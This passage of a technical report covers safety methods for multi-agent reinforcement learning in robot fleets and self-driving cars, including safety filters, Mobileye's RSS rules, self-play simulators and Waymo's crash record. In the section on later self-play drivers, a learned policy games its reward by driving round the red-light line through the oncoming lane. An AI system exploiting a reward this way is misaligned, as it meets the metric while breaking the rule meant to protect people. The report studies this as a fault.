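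| Scenario | Training method | Average travel time | Below required separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No filter or crowding penalty | 676 s | 0.055% |
| Merging | Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% |
| Merging | Filter and crowding penalty | 451 s | 0.021% |
| Crossing | No filter or crowding penalty | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Crossing | Filter only | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Crossing | Filter and crowding penalty | 661 s | 0.056% |

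The full method was the fastest in both scenarios and had the fewest breaches, though it still had some. At the crossing, it was much faster but hardly safer than a policy trained without regard for safety. Training with the filter alone more than doubled the rate of breaches there. The layers clearly improve traffic flow, but the evidence that they improve safety is strong for the merge and weak for the crossing.

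Choi and colleagues also flew three Crazyflie drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing places. With the full method, the drones finished in 12.95 seconds. They then flew a policy that had been trained without the filter, with the filter switched on for the flight. One drone missed its first waypoint because the filter kept it from approaching the others, and it had to go round again, so the flight took 25.29 seconds. The filter kept the drones apart in both flights, so the difference was in efficiency.

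### Deadlock

Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle can satisfy a barrier function indefinitely by stopping. Each robot's policy outputs a command to drive forward, and the safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the robots apart, which is to slow both equally. They slowly approach the minimum distance and stay there, because reversing would be a larger change than waiting.

Zhang and colleagues report that their previous version, which switched between a controller for reaching the goal and one for avoiding collisions, got stuck in this way. The newer version learns a single policy for both and worked better in tests, but their theorem covers only safety, not whether robots reach their goals. Deng and colleagues warn that their correction network may cause deadlocks in narrow passages.

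To break the deadlock, one robot has to give way before the filter forces it to. A fixed priority rule, such as always letting the loaded robot through, can determine which one, or a policy that has learned to look ahead can. Ahmad and colleagues tested how much the learned part contributes by having each car choose its skills at random while the barrier functions stayed in force. Without learned choices to coordinate the cars, success fell from 99 to 65 per cent at the bottleneck and from 99 to 68 per cent at the roundabout.

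Avoiding crowds can also leave drones with less of their task done. In a test with six simulated drones, Choi and colleagues tried a training variant in which drones had more than one neighbour within the conflict range in 6.9 per cent of records, compared with 15.1 per cent for their chosen method. But those drones reached an average of 1.74 out of three waypoints, compared with 2.42 for the chosen method.

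A deadlock can also become a safety problem. A stationary warehouse robot only loses time, but a drone that hovers indefinitely drains its battery, and an air taxi in forward flight cannot wait at all.

### Delay, sensing errors and lost messages

The barrier condition uses the current distance, but a real robot acts on a slightly old reading. Suppose the robots in the first example start from rest, 3 metres apart, with readings that are one second out of date. For the first second their readings stay at 3 metres, so they close at 2 metres per second and reach the 1-metre minimum. Over the next second their readings fall from 3 metres to 1, so they keep moving, close the last metre and touch. With α at 1 per second, delays of up to about 0.37 seconds do not take the robots below the minimum in this idealised case. A larger α lowers this limit.

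Engineers can allow for delay and sensing error by subtracting a margin from h. If each robot's position is accurate to within 5 centimetres, the measured distance between two robots may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres. If readings are a tenth of a second old and each robot can travel at 2 metres per second, the robots may have come 40 centimetres closer since then. The margin is therefore 50 centimetres. At a measured distance of 3 metres, the robots should treat h as 1.5 instead of 2, and close at no more than 1.5 metres per second. The guarantee then covers any error or delay up to those limits, but not a sensor that misses the other robot completely.

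Lost messages cause a different kind of error when robots share the limit by exchanging proposals. In the earlier example, A proposes 2 metres per second and B proposes 1. If B's message never arrives and A assumes that B is standing still, A drives at 2. B has received A's message, so it works out the agreed answer and drives at 0.5. Together they close at 2.5 metres per second, which is over the limit, although each solved its own problem correctly. Fixed shares avoid this error, as does a policy that needs only local sensing. In the previous version of the method by Zhang and colleagues, robots exchanged their intended actions whenever the learned policy was not safe enough. The newer version drops this step.

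The laboratory flights by Choi and colleagues did not test these weaknesses. A motion-capture system measured the drones' positions a hundred times a second, and all three policies ran on one laptop, which sent commands ten times a second. Choi and colleagues list onboard sensing and limited communication range among the topics they have yet to study.

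## Mobileye's driving policy: learned goals inside fixed safety rules

A warehouse operator can install the same safety filter on every robot, but a self-driving car shares the road with human drivers, who have no filter and react to what the car does. Mobileye rejects mileage and simulation as proof that a car is safe. In 2016, it proposed using reinforcement learning to choose what the car should try to do, such as overtake or give way, and a hand-coded planner to keep the car within fixed limits.

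### Why a penalty is not enough

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, treat driving as a negotiation between several agents. A driver merging into busy traffic has to judge who will make room, and may have to edge over to find out. Writing a rule for every such encounter will probably produce a policy that is too simple, and a car that always waits holds up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues therefore want the car to learn how to negotiate.

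Other drivers also break the assumption behind the Markov game, that the next joint state depends only on the current joint state and joint action. A driver who has already let two cars in may refuse a third, and nothing in the current positions and speeds reveals this. The researchers use a policy gradient method, which does not need the assumption. After each trip, the training program estimates how to change the network from

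R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where R is the total reward for the trip, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the network's weights so that this action becomes more likely. Actions from trips with a high reward therefore gain probability. The formula contains no model of the other drivers, and it is right on average even if their behaviour depends on the distant past.

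But R multiplies the whole expression, so a reward that varies widely from trip to trip makes the estimate vary widely too. Suppose an ordinary trip earns between −1 and 1, a crash earns −r, and the policy crashes with probability p. Crashes then lower the average reward by pr. If pr is much smaller than 1, reckless overtaking may gain more reward than the crashes lose. To deter rare crashes, r must be well above 1/p.

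The variance of R is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Crashes alone contribute pr² to the average of R², and the average of R is no further from zero than pr + (1 − p), so

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

When p is tiny and r is at least 1/p, the right-hand side is close to pr², which is itself at least 1/p.

For p = 10⁻⁹, the example in the paper, the penalty must exceed a billion points and the variance is at least about a billion. The standard deviation is then about 32,000 points, although the rewards for ordinary trips differ by at most 2. The program would have to average the rewards from about a billion trips to estimate the mean to within a point, and a crash would occur on average once in a billion trips.

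A smaller gain from recklessness does not reduce the number of trips needed. If the gain is 0.01 points per trip, a penalty of 10 million points is enough to offset it, and the variance drops to about 100,000. But the program now has to detect a difference of 0.01 points, which again takes about a billion trips. Programmers often reduce noise by subtracting from R a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

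The lemma assumes that trips are sampled as they occur in traffic. A simulator that uses importance sampling can concentrate on the moments before a likely crash and needs far fewer trips. The lemma is therefore a stronger argument against learning safety from ordinary driving than against learning it from staged emergencies.

### Goals from the network, limits from the planner

The 2016 design splits the policy in two. The learned part outputs goals, called Desires: a target speed, a position across the road in half-lane steps, and a label for each nearby vehicle (give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of it). A planner then looks for the path with the lowest cost, where the cost rises as the path departs from the goals. For example, a car giving way to a lorry should reach the point where their paths cross at least half a second after the lorry. A path that gets the car there only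 0.2 seconds after the lorry falls short by 0.3 seconds, so it has a cost of 0.3 before weighting.

These costs are preferences that the planner can trade against one another, but it must always obey the hard limits. The path must stay on the roadway, and it must not come close to the predicted position of another vehicle at about the same time. Training does not alter these limits. If the network decides to go ahead of the lorry when there is no room, the planner rejects every path that cuts too close, and the car loses time. Ahmad and colleagues' simulated cars similarly combine learned skills with fixed barrier functions.

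In the experiments, though, the planned path covered only about one second. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs more than six seconds to stop. A path can therefore be clear for a second and still lead to a state from which a crash is unavoidable. The 2016 paper contains no proof that its limits prevent this.

### The double merge

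The researchers tried the design on a double merge, where cars join a shared stretch of road from both sides and some must cross to the other side before it ends. A trip takes about 25 seconds, or 250 steps at ten decisions a second, and the noise in the gradient grows with the number of steps. To reduce this noise, they broke each decision into smaller ones. The car chooses whether to change lane, then whether to go, wait or "push" by driving on the lane marking, then whether to change speed, and then how to label each vehicle. It can make the broad choices less often and learn the detailed ones from two or three seconds of driving, which cuts the number of steps about tenfold.

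The networks first learned to imitate human drivers, then improved by self-play in a simulator. The researchers divided the simulated cars into two groups and trained one while the other's policy stayed fixed, alternating the roles over ten rounds. This is multi-agent reinforcement learning, although only one group learned at a time. Each car observed the position, speed and heading of every other car within 100 metres.

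Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues released videos of the test but no success or crash rates. They call it a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on Mobileye's own software and data. They left comparison with other methods to future work. Videos can show that the cars are able to merge, but they provide no failure rate for the 3/n bound or any other statistical test.

### A following distance for the worst case

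In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published a more complete set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It expresses mathematically the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS is based on five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The limits apply however a car chooses its goals, so they can constrain either a learned policy or a hand-written one.

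The simplest limit concerns two cars in one lane. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The car behind speeds up as much as it can during its response time, then brakes only as hard as the rules require. To avoid a collision even then, the gap must be at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration, b is the least braking it must then apply, and B is the most braking the front car will apply.

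If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the worst case is that the rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during its 0.5-second response time and then brakes at only 4, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car travels 12.9 metres during the response time and reaches 26.5 metres per second. It then needs 87.8 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 39.1. The gap must be at least 12.9 + 87.8 − 39.1 = 61.6 metres, or about two and a half seconds of driving at the initial speed.

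### The proof by induction

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. For the first ρ seconds after the situation becomes dangerous, the rear car may do anything, including accelerate at its maximum rate. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

The proof starts when the rear car first sets off, which the rules permit only if the gap is safe. The cars cannot collide while the gap stays safe, because it would have to shrink below d before reaching zero. If the gap does shrink below d, it was exactly d at the moment of crossing, and d is by definition enough for the worst case that follows. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. In both cases, the next time it drives freely it starts from a safe gap, so the same argument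 applies again. The formula for d describes the states from which the car can still brake in time, which form a controlled invariant set.

When a car has several neighbours, it calculates the required response to each one separately and follows the strictest. Pairwise limits like these conflicted in the previous section, where one robot had to move in two directions at once to escape its neighbours. RSS avoids this conflict by never requiring a car to speed up because someone is approaching from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such a requirement could contradict the other rules if the car in front were braking at the same moment.

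Mobileye extends the argument to several lanes by also defining a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars that drive side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one drifts towards the other, it has to stop drifting. Further definitions cover junctions, oncoming traffic and pedestrians. For example, a car with a green light still has to brake, if it has room, for a car stuck in the junction.

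### What the car can promise

This design cannot prevent every crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane with other cars on all sides, which has no room to escape if one of them swerves into it. A car could avoid such positions only by staying off any motorway with more than two lanes, which they consider equivalent to not driving at all.

They therefore claim only that a car that follows the rules will not cause a crash, and that if every road user follows them, there will be no crashes. The second result, which they call "utopia", is a safety guarantee, but one of its assumptions is that everyone else drives properly.

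That assumption fails daily. With the values used above, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need a gap of about 111 metres, far more than most people leave on a busy road. The first claim still holds, because it depends mainly on what the car itself does. But "cause" here means failing to respond as the rules require, so the proof shows only that the car obeys the rules, not that the rules match what a court or a bereaved family would call blame. The researchers first tried making the rear car responsible for any rear-end collision, but that rule gives the wrong answer when the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind.

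### Checking each move by reachability analysis

A formula for the gap suits a road with clear lanes. Where cars can move in many directions, a program can instead use reachability analysis to calculate everywhere other vehicles could be over the next few seconds, and allow the car only moves that avoid those places. Krasowski's doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses this method to protect a single learning vehicle.

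In the simplest case, a van 80 metres ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 3. After one second it must be between 96 and 101.5 metres from the car's present position, and after two seconds between 104 and 126. If it brakes fully, it stops at 105 metres. The car is travelling at 25 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 78 metres to stop. It can safely drive on for another second, because it could then still stop at 103 metres. Driving on for 1.5 seconds would put its stopping point at about 116 metres, so the program blocks that move.

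The program repeats the check at each step while the vehicle is moving. Krasowski explains that verifying the whole policy in advance would instead require engineers to consider every possible traffic situation, and to start again after every update. The check also works during training, so the vehicle never has to crash to learn. In her numerical tests, protected agents typically learned at least as fast as agents that received safety information only through the reward. She also ran two of the general methods on hardware and found them fast enough for real-time use.

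Protection reduces efficiency somewhat. In one of her illustrations, a vehicle with a hard guarantee slows down to let an obstacle pass and reaches its goal later than vehicles with weaker guarantees. If engineers define safety too crudely, the only move the program can prove safe at a city junction may be to stand still. This work treats the other vehicles as obstacles that may do anything within set limits, not as learners, and their future movements are the hardest part to model. Engineers who use reachability analysis therefore have to choose those limits, just as users of RSS have to choose a, b and B.

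### Who picks the numbers

Small changes in these values make a large difference to the required gap. The table shows the gap for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with one value changed at a time.

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Values used above | 61.6 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 32.3 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 17.7 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 69.4 m |
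| Front car may stop instantly | 100.7 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 s to respond | 110.6 m |

With the original values and cars 5 metres long, one lane could carry about 1,350 cars an hour. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 metres per second squared, capacity rises to about 2,400. Merging is harder still, because the car needs a safe gap both ahead and behind. At 25 metres per second, it needs a space of about 128 metres, which may never open up in heavy traffic.

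Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules with this problem in mind. They reject a stricter reading of the duty of care, under which a car could change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, because a car that followed it would block traffic. They also expect automated cars to respond faster than people and to guarantee harder braking. Dense traffic is usually slow, and at 5 metres per second the original values require a gap of only 6.6 metres.

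But a shorter gap is safe only if the assumption behind it is true. A 32.3-metre gap based on the rear car braking at 6 metres per second squared will be about 29 metres too short if wet leaves reduce that to 4 while the car in front still brakes at 8. The front car can also break an assumption by hitting a stationary lorry and stopping almost at once. A car 61.6 metres behind would then have to brake at about 7.2 metres per second squared to avoid the wreck, which might be possible on a dry road but is no longer covered by the proof.

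Assuming that the front car can stop instantly would close this gap in the proof, but it would also mean treating every moving car as if it were parked. The researchers conclude that regulators should choose the values, because these values determine what one driver may expect of another. A company that chose its own values would be deciding how much risk other people on the road must accept.

### When the sensors are wrong

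The formula assumes that the measured distances and speeds are correct. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 1 metre per second, the calculated gap in the example is about 3 metres too short. As with barrier functions, a margin can cover an error of known size but not a car that the sensors miss entirely.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. They say this would make fatal errors as rare as one in a billion hours of driving, and that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to check it. Such a figure could come roughly from the 3/n bound. If each system gets through 100,000 hours without a dangerous error, its error rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 hours. If the two systems fail independently, both would fail in the same hour less than about once in a billion hours.

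The result depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If 1 per cent of one system's errors come from conditions that also make the other fail, such as an unusual object or thick spray, both fail together about three times in 10 million hours, which is 300 times the target. Mobileye pairs cameras with radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser light. This pairing should share fewer weaknesses than two camera systems would, but showing that it shares almost none would require a great deal of data, as Butler and Finelli's discussion of flight computers suggests.

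### Blameless crashes

A car can follow the RSS rules perfectly and still make crashes more likely. In a single lane, the front car's only duty to the car behind is not to brake harder than the limit B. If faulty sensors keep reporting obstacles that don't exist, the car may brake sharply many times a day. Drivers who follow too closely will sometimes hit it, injuring people in both cars, although under RSS the following driver is at fault each time.

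Pedestrians raise a similar difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian waiting at a red light at a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed, assuming the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. But a careful driver who saw a child running towards the kerb would slow down before the child reached it.

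RSS partly addresses this. When another road user behaves improperly, the car must brake or swerve if that would prevent a crash without causing another, but this duty begins only once the situation is dangerous. Engineers can also choose stricter values for streets where children play, and the learned part of the policy can drive more cautiously than the limits require. The proof does not cover how well it does so, and only injury counts can show whether blameless cars also hurt fewer people.

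### A standard for assumptions

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions used in safety models for automated driving. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes its core as a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which anyone who builds such a model has to take into account. In RSS, one such assumption would be the hardest that the car in front might brake. The standard also includes methods to help check that a model considers all the assumptions. It is not tied to RSS, and a companion paper from IEEE describes how several formal safety models use such assumptions.

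IEEE (2026) lists two additions, guidance on applying the assumptions (IEEE 3321, April 2025) and an amendment covering more scenarios and kinds of road user (May 2026). According to a draft abstract, IEEE intended the guidance to help developers find suitable values for a given situation and update them as the situation changes. This suggests developers still choose many of the values, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set them.

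### The rules in Mobileye's cars

Mobileye already sells SuperVision, a system that steers, changes lanes and turns at junctions while the driver watches the road. Mobileye's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to American regulators, states that RSS constrains the system's driving decisions. Zeekr, a Chinese car brand, launched SuperVision in 2021, and Mobileye had delivered more than 350,000 systems by the end of 2025. The system is in daily use, but a human supervises every trip, so its crash record reflects the driver's attention as well as the rules.

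The products meant to work without this supervision were not yet on sale. Chauffeur, which is meant to let the driver look away from the road, was due to include RSS. Drive, which is for driverless vehicles, was still being developed and tested. Mobileye announced its own robotaxi business in June 2026, and Ride AI's *Mobileye Is Finally Doing Their Own Robotaxis* reports that the company plans to start with about 100 vehicles in one American city in 2027.

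The learned part has also changed. On Mobileye's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* in January 2026, chief executive Amnon Shashua said the company now trains its driving policy by self-play in a simulator, a method it calls Artificial Community Intelligence. He explained that a car's actions change what other road users do, so learning to plan may take more recorded driving than even a large fleet can practically collect. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on real road layouts, each with millions of possible behaviours. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, calls the method multi-agent reinforcement learning. On the call, Shashua called it "self-play reinforcement learning", and the company has not published enough detail to show how many of the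 simulated road users learn.

Shashua said that the simulator can produce a billion hours of driving overnight. An event that happens once in a billion hours would still occur only about once a night, which is the difficulty the 2016 lemma describes. Mobileye addresses this by adding rare, dangerous situations to the simulation at high density and keeping a separate safety layer around the trained policy. In Shashua's example of a police officer standing in the road, the safety layer keeps the car from hitting the officer, while another part of the system has to determine that the car should wait or take a different route instead of trying to overtake.

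Mobileye delivered the 350,000 SuperVision systems before it presented this training method in January 2026, so they are not evidence about the method. They could become evidence if the company updates them with a policy trained this way and publishes how they perform.

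## Driverless cars judged by their record

Judging cars by their driving record doesn't require a model of the road, and the record includes injuries from every kind of failure, even those nobody thought to model. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now has a record long enough to compare with that of human drivers, so it is the best available case for establishing safety empirically. Waymo trains its cars partly by reinforcement learning but has not described the method as multi-agent. Driving policies known to come from self-play have mostly been tested only in simulation, where a policy from Apple has the longest record.

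### GigaFlow: a policy trained among copies of itself

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GigaFlow, a simulator in which one neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each simulated world holds up to 150 of these agents, and 38,400 worlds run at once on eight processors. Each agent starts at a random place on one of eight maps and has to reach a random destination. It gains reward for arriving and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, harsh manoeuvres, and running red lights or stop signs.

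Rewards and penalties vary in size from agent to agent. One driver incurs a large penalty for running a red light and another a very small one, so the network learns a range of driving styles, including a few drivers who go against the traffic. The network receives the settings of the agent it controls but not those of the others, so it cannot tell in advance whether an approaching car will stop. These differences between agents provide some of the variety that self-play among identical copies would lack.

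A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. Most of this driving is uneventful, so the training program discards up to 80 per cent of the samples, dropping those in which the outcome was close to the critic's prediction.

The researchers then tested the policy, without further training, on three driving benchmarks built by others: CARLA, which has hand-designed hazards, and nuPlan and Waymax, which are based on recorded traffic. It beat the best specialised policy on each. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged it at fault in five. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into it or the scenario began with a collision under way.

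They also ran a long test in which every road user was a copy of the policy, set to put safety first. The average distance between incidents was over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 829,000 kilometres.

Each Waymax scenario covers less than 100 metres, so together they cover at most 4,400 kilometres, and five at-fault collisions in that distance is at least one per 880 kilometres. The scenarios include many merges and difficult turns, and the long test had less random disturbance, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Even so, a gap of more than three thousandfold suggests that the 3-million-kilometre result depends largely on who else is on the road. The Go programs that lost to weak opponents had the same problem. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also point out that they worked only in simulation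 and largely left out recognising objects from sensor data.

### Later self-play drivers

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The two networks were a tenth the size of GigaFlow's and had far less training. They scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's test routes, compared with 93 for GigaFlow, although the better one collided with other road users about as rarely as GigaFlow did.

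Some of the faults came from the reward. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points for crossing it. The policy sometimes avoided this penalty by driving around the end of the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the rest arose because CARLA counts violations differently from the training simulator.

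Copies of a policy can also settle on conventions that no human driver shares. In 63 staged meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the meetings. That works when both cars have the same habit, but a human driver on the side road would expect to wait, and a human driver following the car on the main road would not expect it to stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies are not ready for real traffic.

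*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Adding some human driving data to the training can reduce the divergence. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9 per cent of tests among rule-based cars. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving reduced this to 16.8 per cent. Training on 10,000 maps with no human data reduced it further, to 3.2 per cent.

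Other projects deal with what GigaFlow left out. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving, whereas GigaFlow moved everyone like a vehicle. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies on simple rendered images instead of lists of positions. PlusAI, which develops driverless lorries, may be closest to using self-play on the road. It says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it trains its lorries this way, but this is a company's description of its own product, not a safety record.

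### How Waymo trains its cars

In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a large model that it adapts to three tasks: driving, simulating traffic, and criticising the driving. Each version is too large for its job, so Waymo trains a smaller network to imitate it. Waymo also trains the driving network by reinforcement learning in the simulator. It uses the critic to find poor driving in records of real trips, then generates better alternatives for the driving network to learn from.

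In Waymo's simulator, the other road users react to what the car does, but Waymo has not said whether they also learn, which would make this multi-agent reinforcement learning. Its road record is therefore evidence about how a partly learned driver performs among people, but not about multi-agent training unless the company discloses more.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard system checks each of the network's planned paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. This resembles a shield, but Waymo calls the checker "AI-based" and says it also uses reinforcement learning. Waymo has published neither the full list of rules nor a proof that they keep the car safe.

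### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, whoever was at fault. The counts below are calculated from those figures. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals that treat the human crash rate as exactly known.

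| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, so any serious doubt must be about the human benchmark. Waymo derives it from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

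Many people never report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo must report all of its own. For crashes with any injury, Waymo adjusts for this by assuming that 32 per cent of human crashes go unreported. If all of them were reported, the number expected of human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

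The comparison does not adjust for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car is a harder standard. Waymo cites an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than recent models driven by people. The reduction was 92 per cent compared with all human-driven cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

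Waymo's smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, compared with an expected 169, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes. At junctions it had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404. The totals do not show which vehicle was behind in the rear-end crashes. Some may be blameless crashes caused by sudden braking, which Mobileye's rules also permit.

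Waymo produced these figures itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have passed peer review. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute says the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions.

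Some of the criticism relies on crash totals that don't account for miles driven. *California to Waymo* (2026), from the truckers' magazine Land Line, notes that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes of autonomous vehicles reported in California in 2026. That count mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

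### Deaths, and new software

By the RAND study's estimate, driverless cars would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, but American news outlets reported two fatal crashes involving them in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another car then struck him.

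Neither report suggests that the Waymo caused the crash, but RAND's calculation, like Waymo's own comparison, counts crashes regardless of fault. The first row of the table includes fatal crashes, which limits the total to three, although Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not obtain a police report. With two deaths in 271 million miles, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate that RAND used. On this record, Waymo could be much safer than human drivers or somewhat more deadly. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

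Waymo argues from serious injuries and simulation instead of from deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The Waymo policy avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started each one, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. A car with 95 per cent fewer serious crashes seems unlikely to have more fatal ones, but this assumes that deaths follow the same pattern as injuries, which the count of deaths cannot yet confirm.

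The 271 million miles were also driven by many versions of the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would restart the count after every change. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic braking. Pooled data show whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but whether next month's software will do so depends on the process that approves it.

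Waymo's fleet now drives over 4 million miles a week, enough to reveal some bad releases quickly. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in that distance and Waymo has averaged fewer than three, so a release that was only as safe as the average person would stand out within a week or two. A release's serious-injury rate takes longer to judge. Four weeks without a serious injury would lower the upper limit on that rate only to 0.19 per million miles, just below the human rate of 0.21. To show a death rate below that of human drivers, a single version would have to run unchanged for more than a year without a death.

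### Stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta as children were getting off. NHTSA reasoned that because Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week, its cars had probably done the same before.

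By 1 December, Austin's school district had counted 20 cases of Waymo robotaxis driving around stopped school buses since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's had counted six, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In one Austin case, a pupil was still crossing the road. Nobody was hurt, so none of these events appears in the crash figures.

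That month Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a car waiting for a bus could register that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 22 million miles in that period.

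Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025) that they now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin district reported five more incidents in November after the company said it had made changes (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

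In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped,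 so human drivers are a low standard for comparison here.

### Closed freeway lanes

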